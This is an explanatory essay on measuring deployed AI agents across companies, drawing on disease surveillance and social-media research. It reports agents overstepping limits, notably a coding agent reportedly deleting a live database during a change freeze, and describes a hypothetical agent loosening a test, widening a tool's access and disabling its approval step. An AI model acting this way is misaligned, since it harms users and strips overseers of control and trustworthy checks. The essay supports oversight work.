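# Designing Long-Running Observatories for Deployed AI Agents

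## What an observatory of AI agents would measure

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps, using tools that read or change things outside it. It may search a company's files, edit code, send email or pay for a hotel room, often with nobody watching each step. An observatory for agents would be a standing system that measures them across many companies for years, using a fixed method. It would track how many agents there are, what they do, how their behaviour changes and how often they cause harm. Only parts of such a system exist, so some simple questions have no answer. For example, nobody knows in what share of last month's agent runs the agent did something its user had forbidden. A run is one task, from the user's request until the agent stops.

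According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), an agent on the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The registry holds 487 public records of agent-related events. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) draws on 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, 97 of them about the coding agent Claude Code and 61 about its rival Codex. These counts don't show that Claude Code is more dangerous, because it may simply have more users, or users who complain more often on GitHub, the code-hosting site where 205 of the reports came from. Both collections lack a denominator, the number of runs, agents or actions in which the event could have happened.

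To answer the question, someone would have to decide which software counts as an agent and count all the runs, including the uneventful ones. For each run they examined, they would need a record of what the user had ruled out and what the agent then did. They would also need a reader who applied the same definition of "forbidden" every time. Many organisations could not do this for their own agents. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off and only 49% can audit every action an agent takes.

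### Model, harness and instance

Researchers do not agree on what an agent is. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of agent products, includes only systems that work with little oversight, pursue complex goals, change their environment and cope with loosely worded tasks. In practice, a system had to be able to make at least three tool calls without help and have write access to a computer. The Index also excludes products that a company uses only internally and agents that only write code, which left 30 of 95 candidates. A bot that looks up an order and refunds it meets only Anthropic's definition, so surveys using the two definitions would cover different populations.

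Every agent contains a model, the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the usual description of a model as a core component of an AI system does not settle where the model ends and the rest of the system begins. In an agent, most of the rest is called the harness, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions and usually writes its logs. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) uses an example from Anthropic's documentation, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

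The same model can behave very differently in another harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a test of 50 programming tasks on which the model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The size of the gap is uncertain because these scores represent only one and six completed tasks. The paper also cites OpenAI's measurements of how readily its models compromise computer systems outside their assignment. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the harness and instructions of a released product instead of a research set-up. This is a preliminary result from one company on one test. Even if the true effect were a tenth as large, an observatory that recorded only the model's name would group together agents with very different risks.

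An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, set up for one user or task. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares instances to individual aircraft. Each aircraft has a tail number, so a regulator can look up the incidents and repairs of that aircraft as well as those of its type. Agent instances had no equivalent, and the paper proposed one so that an investigator could link an incident to the instance, the user or the whole system.

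### One deployment, counted five ways

Suppose an insurer gives each of its 10,000 claims handlers an instance of the same agent product, which runs on a single model. In November each handler gives the agent about 100 tasks, and each task takes about 20 tool calls. In 500 runs, spread across 200 handlers, the agent sends a letter that the handler had told it to hold back.

| Unit | Number in November | Number with a forbidden letter | Rate |
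|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Product | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Instance | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| Run | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |
| Tool call | 20,000,000 | 500 | 0.0025% |

A newspaper could report that the agent disobeyed one handler in 50 or that it disobeyed in one run in 2,000, and both would be true. If the handlers delegate twice as many tasks in December and the agent remains equally reliable, the rate per run stays at 0.05%, but the rate per handler rises because more handlers come across a forbidden letter.

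Counting gets harder when agents copy themselves. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection, and asks whether the result is one agent or eighteen. The paper is concerned with legal liability, but the same question affects measured rates. If the insurer's supplier shipped an update that divided every task between an agent and seventeen copies, and the observatory counted each one's work as a run, a million runs would become eighteen million. With the same 500 letters, the rate would fall from one in 2,000 to one in 36,000, even though no customer would be better off.

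Published figures about agents use very different units. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm EMA that counts enterprises. A firm with one out-of-scope run counts as much as a firm with thousands, so the 65% is compatible with almost any rate per run. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) counts tools and covers 177,000 of them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues for using the deployment as the unit, because an agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with access to live systems.

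The available records sometimes limit which unit can be counted. Anthropic cannot reliably group requests from customers' own software into sessions, so it counted individual tool calls for that traffic. The company acknowledges that this gives too much weight to agents that make many calls in a row. An observatory would do best to store each tool call with the run, instance, deployment, harness and model it belongs to. It could then compute every rate in the table, which it could not do from isolated calls.

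### Whom to sample, and how often

An observatory could not read every run, so it would have to sample from a sampling frame, the list or procedure from which it draws the units to measure. For the insurer, the obvious frame is the IT department's inventory of approved agents. Coverage error arises when a frame leaves out part of the population or includes units outside it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites measurements from nearly 10,000 developers' machines. About half of the developers had installed at least one server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents reach tools, and some of the servers found were missing from the central inventory. The vendor behind the figures estimates that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's AI use.

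A vendor's estimate may be well off, but suppose it holds for the insurer's runs. If agents break instructions in 0.05% of the visible third of runs and 0.2% of the rest, the true rate is 0.15%, but the insurer will keep finding 0.05% however many approved runs it examines. Frames can also include too much. For example, several of the riskiest groups of actions in Anthropic's traffic appeared to be security evaluations. An outsider can't easily complete the frame by watching for agents at work, since most of the products that Staufer and colleagues catalogued do not disclose by default that they are AI.

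In a probability sample, every unit on the list being sampled has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Picking one run in a thousand at random from a complete log meets this condition, and the known chance lets a statistician calculate a margin of error. Rare events need large samples. If one run in 2,000 contains a forbidden act, a random sample of 1,000 runs will more likely than not include no such runs. Estimating the rate to within about 20% either way takes about 100 cases, or about 200,000 runs.

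Most evidence on agents comes from samples in which each member's chance of being included is unknown. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 people who described themselves as builders of agents. Of the 111 who reported how far along their systems were, 82% said in production or in a pilot. Nobody knows how likely any given builder was to be among the 111, so the gap between that 82% and the figure for all builders is also unknown.

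An observatory can measure the same agents repeatedly, which is called a panel, or draw a new sample each round, which is called a repeated cross-section. *AgentPulse* (2026) works like a panel. It tracks 18 signals for each of 50 agent products, although products with no public code or marketplace page score zero on the adoption signals. A panel can show whether the same agent has changed, but it misses new agents. New monthly samples keep up with the population, but they make it hard to separate changes in the agents from changes in who uses them. Anthropic had this problem in early 2026, when the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled. The company could only hypothesise that the new users were part of the reason.

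Drift is a change over time in the measured quantity, and it can come from the model, the harness, the users or the measuring instrument. Gertler and colleagues note that harnesses change between releases, between runs and, where agents can edit their own tools and settings, during a run. In their example, an agent loosens a test so that unfinished work passes, then gives a new tool write access, then turns off the approval step for that tool. The measuring instrument may itself be a language model, as Claude was in Anthropic's study, and replacing it with a more capable model could lead to more violations being found in identical behaviour.

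Epidemiologists distinguish incidence, the number of new events in a period, from prevalence, the share of a population affected at one time. The insurer's 500 letters are a measure of incidence. Prevalence suits conditions that last, such as an instance whose stored memory contains instructions from an attacker. When a condition is rare and its prevalence is steady, prevalence roughly equals the rate of new cases multiplied by how long each case lasts. If ten of the insurer's 10,000 instances pick up such instructions every day and staff take thirty days to notice, about 300 instances, or 3%, are affected at any time. If staff take two days, about 20 are affected, or 0.2%. An observatory that published only prevalence would report this change as a fifteenfold improvement, even though attackers succeed just as often.

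### From one company's monitoring to measurement across companies

Some companies already monitor their own agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest level. These figures include the total number of runs monitored, which collections of public reports lack. But OpenAI set the alert levels itself and looked only at internal use, so 1,000 alerts at another company could mean something different. An observatory would have to use the same unit, sampling method and definition of a violation at every operator. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) observes that there is little public data even on where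 and how people deploy agents.

The fullest inventory of the obstacles is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and on three online workshops held in April and May 2025 with 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from a NIST consortium. Reviewers sorted the workshop statements and excerpts from the papers by theme. The report describes what practitioners find difficult but does not measure how common or serious each difficulty is. Its literature review stopped at June 2025, when agents were less widespread than they are now.

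The map has six categories of monitoring. Functionality covers whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring covers whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure. Human factors covers quality and transparency to people, security covers attacks and misuse, and compliance covers laws and directives. Large-scale impacts, the loosest of the six, covers whether the system promotes human flourishing. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. The insurer's forbidden letter, for example, could go under functionality, under security if an attacker's text had prompted it, or under compliance if it was forbidden because of a privacy law. Two operators counting events by category could therefore file the same event in different places.

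Rao and colleagues cover only the monitoring of an AI system and the components it directly interacts with, not measures of the wider ecosystem such as adoption. An observatory therefore falls outside their scope, but much of what they collected applies to it even more strongly. Denominators are hard to obtain because a model's developer does not know how customers use the model unless a deployer monitors that use and passes the information on. Employees also use AI on personal accounts and devices, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, may run where no central party sees them. Matching records between companies is difficult too, because agent identifiers have no common standard and logs are scattered across distributed systems.

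Counts of harm are also flawed. Workshop participants complained that incident monitoring depends on news coverage, and each public incident database applies its own criteria. Tracking any of this over years requires an agreed baseline, a way to detect drift and long-term funding, all of which the document lists among its gaps and barriers.

Common identifiers and log formats are mostly an engineering problem, and an industry can agree on them if it wants to. Companies' incentives look harder to change. Participants said that companies have little reason to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. Activity logs may also contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. Better sampling does not help an observatory that cannot get the logs. Sustaining outside testing is also a problem. One participant remarked that third-party evaluations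 "are often one-off events", and Rao and colleagues list how to sustain them among their open questions.

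## Disease surveillance: influenza networks and the UK COVID-19 infection survey

Epidemiologists have already faced many of the problems an agent observatory would face. Many people with flu never see a doctor, clinics apply definitions differently, and funding runs short once an emergency passes. No surveillance system has solved all of these problems, but their errors differ, so an observatory could combine several kinds of surveillance.

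### Clinics as sentinels

A sentinel network collects regular reports from a limited set of sites instead of counting every case. In the US Outpatient Influenza-like Illness Surveillance Network (ILINet), about 4,000 outpatient providers tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) each week how many patients they saw for any reason and how many had influenza-like illness. They reported more than 124 million patient visits in the 2024–25 season, according to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*.

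The case definition is a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough, a sore throat or both. Clinics can apply it without a laboratory test, but it also picks up COVID-19 and other infections with the same symptoms. Until 2021, the definition excluded patients whose symptoms had a known cause other than flu. CDC then dropped that exclusion, which could raise the figures even if no more people fell ill.

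CDC calculates the percentage of visits that meet the definition in each state, then weights the states by population. Missing reports distort a percentage less than a count. Suppose the clinics record 3,000 cases in 100,000 visits one week, and half the clinics fail to report the next. The count falls to 1,500, but the percentage stays at 3% as long as the missing clinics resemble the others.

The percentage does not measure how many Americans have flu, because nobody knows how many ill people stayed at home. CDC also warns that the data may over-represent some populations. CDC sets each region's baseline at the average for weeks with little flu plus two standard deviations. For 2025–26, the baseline is 2.0% in the region that includes Kansas and 4.5% in the one that includes New York, so a reading of 3% would be high only in the Kansas region.

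These flaws don't necessarily hide trends if they stay the same. In the CDC's *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, German, Lee and colleagues point out that a system with low sensitivity can still track trends while its sensitivity stays roughly constant. If clinics consistently see one in ten ill people, a rise from 1,000 recorded cases to 2,000 means that illness has doubled. But if alarming news coverage raises that share to two in ten, recorded cases double with no extra illness.

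In a sentinel network for agents, a few hundred operators could report each week how many runs they had and in how many of those an agent did something forbidden. The insurer from the earlier example could supply both numbers for its approved agents. Operators who volunteer are probably more careful than average, so the rate would probably be too low, but a sudden rise across many operators at once would still be worth investigating.

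The network would have to keep routine reports apart from incident reports. CDC separates flu test results in a similar way. Public health laboratories often receive samples that have already tested positive elsewhere, so CDC publishes their results separately and uses clinical laboratory results to track the timing and intensity of flu.

### A random sample of households

To estimate the level of infection in a population, epidemiologists need to test people who had no reason to seek a test. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) began doing this in April 2020 with its Coronavirus (COVID-19) Infection Survey. To start quickly, it invited households that had taken part in earlier official surveys. From August 2020 it drew random addresses from AddressBase, a commercial list that the mapping agency Ordnance Survey maintains. The survey sampled only private households, which left out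 hospitals and care homes.

Everyone aged two or over in a participating household took a nose and throat swab weekly for five weeks and then monthly. By the end of January 2022, when enrolment stopped, the survey had about 585,000 people in 273,500 households. Laboratories were analysing roughly 390,000 swabs a month.

The UK infection survey was a panel, with new households joining most weeks. Because the same people were tested repeatedly, ONS could measure how long they kept testing positive. It could then combine that duration with prevalence to estimate how many new infections began each day. REACT-1, a parallel study led by Imperial College London, used a repeated cross-section instead.

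Both studies invited people at random, but participation was voluntary. Imperial College London's *Summary of sample extraction and fieldwork dates, and response rates, by round* gives a response rate of 30.5% for REACT-1 in May 2020 and 22.9% in July. *Twin peaks*, an analysis of REACT-1's later rounds, reports that researchers sent 14 million letters over the whole study and got valid results from 17.9% of the people invited. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, the biostatistician Sheila Bird described response to the ONS survey as generally low too.

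ONS used weighting to correct for this. For example, if people over 70 were 10% of a sample but 14% of the population, each of them would count 1.4 times. According to ONS's account of its methods, its statistical model adjusted for age and sex, and for region within England. White people and households of three or more were over-represented, but the model did not adjust for ethnicity or household size because ONS lacked matching population figures for the whole UK.

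Bird objected that weighting assumes that people who respond are like those who don't, which is "seldom true in practice". She worried more about national levels than about comparisons over time within one country. So even a large random survey may be more reliable for trends than for levels, though the infection survey's estimates of levels were far better than the official case counts.

Early official counts missed the large majority of infections. Edelstein, Obi and colleagues (2020), in *SARS-CoV-2 infection in London, England*, tested 1,064 members of a community cohort in April and May 2020. They estimated that 2.2% of Londoners had the virus in early April, with a margin of error from 1.4% to 3.5%. Official testing, which then concentrated on hospital patients, had confirmed only about 5% to 7.6% of infections. Of those who tested positive in April, 22% had no symptoms. The ONS survey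 reached people without symptoms across the country for three years, and changes in eligibility for official tests did not affect whom it sampled.

The survey also supplied a denominator for calculating risk, an estimate of the total number of infections. *The real-time infection hospitalisation and fatality risk across the COVID-19 pandemic* used ONS and REACT-1 data to estimate what share of infected people in England went into hospital or died. If testing had confirmed 6% of infections but officials had recorded every death, dividing deaths by confirmed cases would have overstated the risk of dying almost seventeenfold. The public collections of agent incidents have no comparable denominator.

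A survey of this kind is expensive to keep going. This one needed home visits, couriers and a large laboratory operation. ONS cut its swab target by about a quarter in April 2022 and replaced the visits with posted kits that summer. The survey closed on 31 March 2023, according to *SARS-CoV-2 genomic diversity and within-host evolution in individuals with persistent infection*, which used its swabs.

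The following winter ONS and the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) ran a smaller study. ONS invited about 290,000 former participants, and 139,453 took part. They used rapid lateral flow tests instead of laboratory ones. Prevalence in England and Scotland peaked at 4.54% on 22 December 2023, according to *Estimating COVID-19 incidence and prevalence using lateral flow tests*. But UKHSA tells users not to compare the two studies, because the tests and statistical methods differed. The new figures therefore do not show whether that winter was worse than the one before. An observatory that replaces its classifier should run the old and new versions on the same agent runs for a while, so it can link the two series.

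### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends seemed to offer flu figures without clinics or swabs. Google's engineers looked through 50 million search terms for those whose popularity best matched 1,152 CDC data points. They used these terms to estimate the current share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, whereas the CDC's own figures typically arrived two weeks late.

In February 2013 the journal *Nature* reported that Google's flu estimate was more than double CDC's. The overestimates had started much earlier, and Google's figures were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. A simple forecast from CDC's older figures and the time of year did better, with an average error of 0.311 against 0.486 for Google. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches contained useful information but could not replace reports from clinics.

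One cause was overfitting. With so many candidate terms and so few data points, some terms were bound to match the flu data by chance or because they also peak in winter. The developers had to remove searches about high school basketball, for example. The first version then missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which did not follow the usual season.

The other likely cause was Google's own work on its search engine. In 2011 the company announced that it was suggesting additional searches to users, and in 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "cough". Both changes could have produced more flu-related searches without more flu. A media panic in the 2012–13 season, which many people blamed, can't explain two years of overestimates. The evidence that the search changes were responsible is circumstantial, because Google never published its 45 search terms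 and outsiders could not rerun the model. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), who made this diagnosis, argue in *Twitter*, a reply in *Science*, that such problems are not inherent in big data.

Telemetry, the usage records that a product automatically sends to its supplier, has the same weakness. Suppose an observatory treated clicks on an agent's "undo" button as a sign of unwanted actions. If the supplier made the button larger, the count would rise even if the agent behaved as before. Undo clicks could help an observatory choose which runs to read, but it would still need to read a random sample to estimate the rate of unwanted actions.

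### Sampling the sewers

Wastewater sampling also requires no extra action from the people being monitored. Infected people shed virus whether or not they feel ill, and one sample from a treatment plant covers everyone whose drains lead there, so the result does not depend on who visits a doctor or asks for a test.

*Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US network grew from 295 sites, covering about 12% of the population, to more than 1,800, covering about 45%. The median time from sampling to reporting fell from 14 days in 2022 to seven in 2023. The network detected some of the first US signs of the Omicron variant, but it still does not cover homes without sewers or many rural areas. By June 2026 it had shrunk to about 1,300 sites, and its funding beyond the autumn was in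 doubt, according to The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026).

The concentration of virus in sewage can rise because more residents are infected or because a football match has brought in visitors, so it does not directly show how many people are infected. *An analysis of 45 large-scale wastewater sites in England* set out to estimate community prevalence from sewage, and took its figures for the share of people infected from the ONS survey. Converting the broad wastewater measurements into prevalence estimates therefore depended on the survey's random sample.

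For agents, the closest equivalent to a treatment plant is the company that hosts the model. Every request to a hosted model passes through that company's servers, even if the agent is missing from the insurer's inventory. The host can't observe agents that run open-weight models on their owners' machines, just as a treatment plant can't sample waste from homes without sewers. The host also sees only part of each run. It may see an agent's request to send a letter without learning whether the insurer's software blocked it.

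### Correcting for an imperfect test

Every one of these systems makes some errors in deciding what counts as a case. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. The positives are a mixture of detected cases and false alarms:

apparent prevalence = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

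Rearranging this gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for a language model acting as judge:

true prevalence = (apparent prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 1% of agent runs as violations, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%. The true prevalence is (0.01 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.995 − 1), or about 0.63%. In 100,000 runs, the classifier would catch 503 of about 629 violations and wrongly flag 497 of the 99,371 harmless runs. Even with 99.5% specificity, about half of its 1,000 flags would be false alarms.

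The problem gets worse as violations get rarer. In the insurer's million runs, 500 contained a forbidden letter. The same classifier would find 400 of those but also flag about 5,000 harmless runs, making the apparent rate almost eleven times the true one.

The correction works only if the error rates are well known. In the first example, the true prevalence would be 1.13% if the specificity were 99.9%, and zero if it were 99%. Suppose human reviewers check 1,000 harmless runs and find five false alarms. That narrows the false-alarm rate only to between about 0.2% and 1.2%, so the true prevalence could be anything from zero to about 1%.

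ONS checked the specificity of its test using data from a period when infections were low. Over six weeks in summer 2020, only 159 of 208,730 swabs tested positive, so the specificity would have been above 99.9% even if every positive had been false. ONS was less sure of the sensitivity, which studies put between 85% and 98%, so it published the share of people who would test positive and did not call it prevalence. An observatory could check its classifier's specificity in the same way, by applying it to a large set of runs in which a violation was impossible, such as runs by agents without permission to send anything.

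Language models already do this kind of classifying. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues describe a system at Pinterest that uses one to label a random sample of content every day. They calculate that if 0.1% of views involve a violation and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its positives are false. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), researchers applied a model to 2,977 British police incident logs. Correcting for the model's errors lowered their estimates for all four kinds of vulnerability studied, though the margins of error stayed wide.

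Automated checks can also miss nearly all defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 simulated conversations in one batch, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When a check cannot detect the defects in question, no formula can recover their true rate from an apparent rate of zero. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model used for the check noted suspected bugs in 125, but the developers had built the pass-or-fail result to depend only on crashes and a few fixed rules. An observatory that collected only the pass-or-fail results would have recorded no defects in the batch of 100.

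The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than one, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). And it assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same wherever it is used. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a classifier's errors on comparisons involving AI-written peer reviews and applied them to comparisons between human reviewers, which it described as plausible but untested. An observatory that measured its classifier's errors on insurance agents and applied them to coding agents would be taking a bigger risk. Pinterest avoids part of this risk by having people check a random subsample of the same stream that the model labels.

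### Choosing what to be good at

German and colleagues give nine attributes for judging a surveillance system. Simplicity covers its structure and ease of operation, and flexibility is its capacity to adapt to new needs. Data quality means complete and valid records. Acceptability is people's willingness to take part, and stability means the system works reliably and is available when needed. Timeliness is the speed of each step, and representativeness is how accurately the data describe the population. Sensitivity is the share of cases the whole system detects, which depends partly on how likely cases are to be reported. Predictive value positive is the share of reported cases that are real, which was 50% in the worked example.

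| System | Time to results | Who is in the data | What disturbed the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILINet | Weekly reports | Patients at about 4,000 providers | New case definition in 2021 |
| ONS survey | About 10 days after the last swabs included | Private households that agreed to take part | Closure in 2023 |
| Google Flu Trends | Almost immediate | People who searched on Google | Probably changes to the search engine |
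| US wastewater network | Median of seven days | About 45% of the population in 2024, mostly in cities | Loss of sites |

The fastest system was the least trustworthy, and the most representative one closed after three years. German and colleagues warn that improving one attribute of a surveillance system can harm another, and they advise prioritizing the attributes its purpose requires. An observatory meant to compare rates over years should therefore prioritize representativeness and stability, while one meant to give warnings needs speed. German and colleagues cite a study in which health officials typically learned of a *Shigella* infection 11 days after the first symptoms, by which time the patient could have infected others, who could have infected more.

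Better sensitivity usually costs money, but sometimes not much. In Kentucky in 1983, health staff who asked for reports of hepatitis A instead of waiting for them found nine extra cases. The work cost about $4,300 and prevented an estimated seven infections. An observatory could telephone a random selection of operators each month and ask about unreported incidents. German and colleagues caution that restarting a discontinued system can cost much more than maintaining it, which is a reason to begin with an observatory small enough to keep running after a budget cut.

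### Where agents are unlike infections

People catch a virus one at a time, but a faulty agent can exist in thousands of identical copies from the start, which makes a large sample less informative than its size suggests. ONS tested whole households, which had only about two participants each. An observatory that reads 1,000 runs at each of 100 operators would have much larger groups, and runs at one operator tend to fail together because they share a model and a harness. Even if the correlation between runs at the same operator is only 0.01, the 100,000 runs carry about as much information as 9,100 independent ones. Adding operators would help far more than reading more runs at each.

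Epidemics also grow over days or weeks, so the ONS model could reduce random noise by fitting a smooth curve through seven weeks of results. But a supplier can update every copy of an agent overnight. If the rate of forbidden letters tripled after an update, a smooth curve would show a gradual rise that began before it. The insurer's agents handle about 50,000 runs per working day, so a two-week delay in noticing would expose half a million runs to the fault. An observatory needs the model and harness version of every run to compare the days before and after an update directly.

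An agent's maker can also switch it off. In the ONS survey, between 0.3% and 1.4% of active participants formally withdrew each month, but when a company retires a model, every agent that depends on it leaves the panel on the same day. If the company retired the model because it misbehaved, the remaining agents will look safer than the original population was. The observatory would have to keep the retired agents in its past figures and record why they left.

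Unlike a virus, a company could find out which of its agents an observatory was watching and give those agents stricter settings. To guard against this, the observatory could draw its sample from the logs after the runs have finished, without telling the operator in advance which runs it will read. If it keeps complete logs, it can also go back and look for a kind of violation that nobody had thought of when the agent ran. Most medical tests can't be done retrospectively like this, since a swab taken now can't replace one that a household missed in December 2020.

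## Social-media observatories: platform feeds, random video samples and donated data

The UK infection survey could draw households from a national address list. Researchers who study social media have no such list, because the companies that run the platforms hold the records, much as the makers and operators of AI agents do. Some researchers have relied on data from the platforms, some have sampled public pages without asking the companies, and others have recruited volunteers and recorded what appeared on their screens.

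### Data from the platform

Twitter, now X, was for years the easiest large platform to study. Academics could get about 10 million tweets a month for free through its application programming interface (API), which lets other software request data, as Dang reported for Reuters. A separate low-cost feed, the Decahose, delivered a tenth of all tweets in real time.

A sample drawn from everything posted on a platform lets researchers estimate what share of posts concern a given topic. *How big is YouTube?* (Zuckerman, 2023) gives an invented example in which the Decahose delivers 100 million tweets and 2,500 of them, or one in 40,000, are about the drug ivermectin. By contrast, the campaign group Avaaz reported in 2020 that COVID-19 misinformation had received 3.8 billion views on Facebook in a year. If each of Facebook's roughly three billion users saw only 24 items a day, total views for the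 year would be 26 trillion, and about one in 7,000 would be of misinformation.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offered a tool called CrowdTangle that counted likes, comments, shares and other reactions to public posts. Journalists and researchers used it to see which posts were spreading, but it did not show how many people had seen a post. Meta complained that the data could be incomplete or misleading, according to Nieman Lab. The complaint had some merit, since a post that angers a few people may attract more comments than one that millions read without commenting. But Meta had the view counts that would have shown how many people each post reached.

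Social Science One, a partnership that academics set up with Facebook in 2018, was meant to provide that kind of information. In 2020 it released a dataset on about 38 million web links, with counts of how many people had viewed, clicked and shared them. Facebook added random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had just published on its most widely viewed content. Facebook then admitted that the dataset left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it could not detect. It blamed a technical error and apologised, but researchers had already been working with the data for more than a year.

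The missing users were not a random half, so doubling every count would not have corrected the dataset. Suppose unreliable sites made up 2% of the links that politically engaged users saw and 0.5% of those that everyone else saw. If the two groups saw the same number of links, the true figure would be 1.25%, but the dataset would show 2%. Researchers could allow for the added noise because they knew its size, but they could not allow for the missing users because they did not know about the omission.

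An agent company could make the same mistake, for example by leaving out every run that crashed before the harness wrote its final log entry. Giglietto found the Facebook error only because a second set of figures existed. An observatory could create its own check by doing a few hundred runs through ordinary customer accounts and looking for them in the company's data.

### What happened when access ended

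In early 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company announced that free access to its API would end on 9 February. Researchers had about a week's notice, according to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research Urges Twitter to Keep API Free*. Twitter postponed the date, but free academic access ended later that year. A letter from researchers published by Nieman Lab put the new prices for large customers at $42,000 to $210,000 a month. The most expensive plan offered a fifth as many tweets as the Decahose at about 400 times the price, so each tweet would cost about 2,000 times as much.

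Researchers told the Coalition for Independent Technology Research that the change endangered more than 250 projects. *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023) reported that at least 76 "long-term efforts" would end, including software that other researchers used. Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter?* (2023) reported that by December a further survey had found more than 100 projects cancelled, halted or moved to other platforms. Nobody knows how many projects used Twitter data in total, so these counts don't show what share of the research was lost.

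Research was also skewed toward Twitter before the closure. Quintana Mathé reports in *Building a shared infrastructure to study the internet* that Twitter was the main source of data for internet research in three leading US political science journals, although Americans spent most of their social-media time elsewhere. Research on agents could easily become skewed toward coding agents, because they leave public traces on GitHub and others, such as an insurer's claims agent, leave none.

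CrowdTangle's users had more warning. Meta announced the closure in March 2024 and shut the tool on 14 August, less than three months before the US presidential election. Meta said the closure would let it focus on a replacement, the Meta Content Library, which it had designed partly to meet new legal requirements. When CrowdTangle closed, the library covered Facebook pages, groups and events, and public profiles that were verified or had at least 25,000 followers, according to The Washington Times (2024). Applicants had to belong to a university or a non-profit research organisation, which excluded commercial newsrooms.

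In *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown*, Iyer (2024) describes a survey of 36 people from 34 organisations, taken three months before CrowdTangle closed. Thirty-two expected the closure to hinder their work. Respondents complained that the replacement library limited downloads and did not let them follow particular public figures' accounts. Only four of the 11 who had applied for access had received it. The other seven could not run both tools at once to link their old data series to the new one. The survey probably attracted people with grievances, but any research team without access loses its series, whether or not its case is typical.

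A company that sends an observatory its monthly totals could stop suddenly, perhaps after a bad month. The observatory should agree with the company beforehand on a notice period, a period in which old and new data overlap, and the right to keep all data already received. EU law now gives some researchers a right to platform data, although it has been applied unevenly. A contract can't force a company to renew, so the observatory would also need at least one source the company does not supply.

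### Guessing the addresses of YouTube videos

YouTube offers researchers no random sample of its videos. McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dialing for Videos*, made one by guessing. Every video's address ends in an 11-character identifier. Each of the first ten characters can take 64 values and the last can take 16, so there are 64¹⁰ × 16 = 2⁶⁴ possible identifiers, or about 18.4 quintillion. YouTube appears to assign them at random. The share of random guesses that lead to a video is therefore an estimate of the share of identifiers in use:

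estimated number of videos = 2⁶⁴ × (videos found ÷ identifiers tried)

Trying one identifier at a time would have taken far too long. But YouTube's search engine ignores capitalization, so one search for a string with ten letters covers 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions. With this and other shortcuts, each query covered about 32,000 identifiers, and roughly one query in 50,000 found a video. That is one video per 1.6 billion identifiers, which implies about 11.5 billion videos.

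These figures are rounded from the team's estimates of about 10 billion public videos at the end of 2022 and 13.3 billion a year later. The team needed months on a university computing cluster to find just over 10,000 videos. With that many finds, chance alone would put the estimated total off by only about 2% either way. The error could be larger if an assumption is wrong, for example if YouTube doesn't assign identifiers at random.

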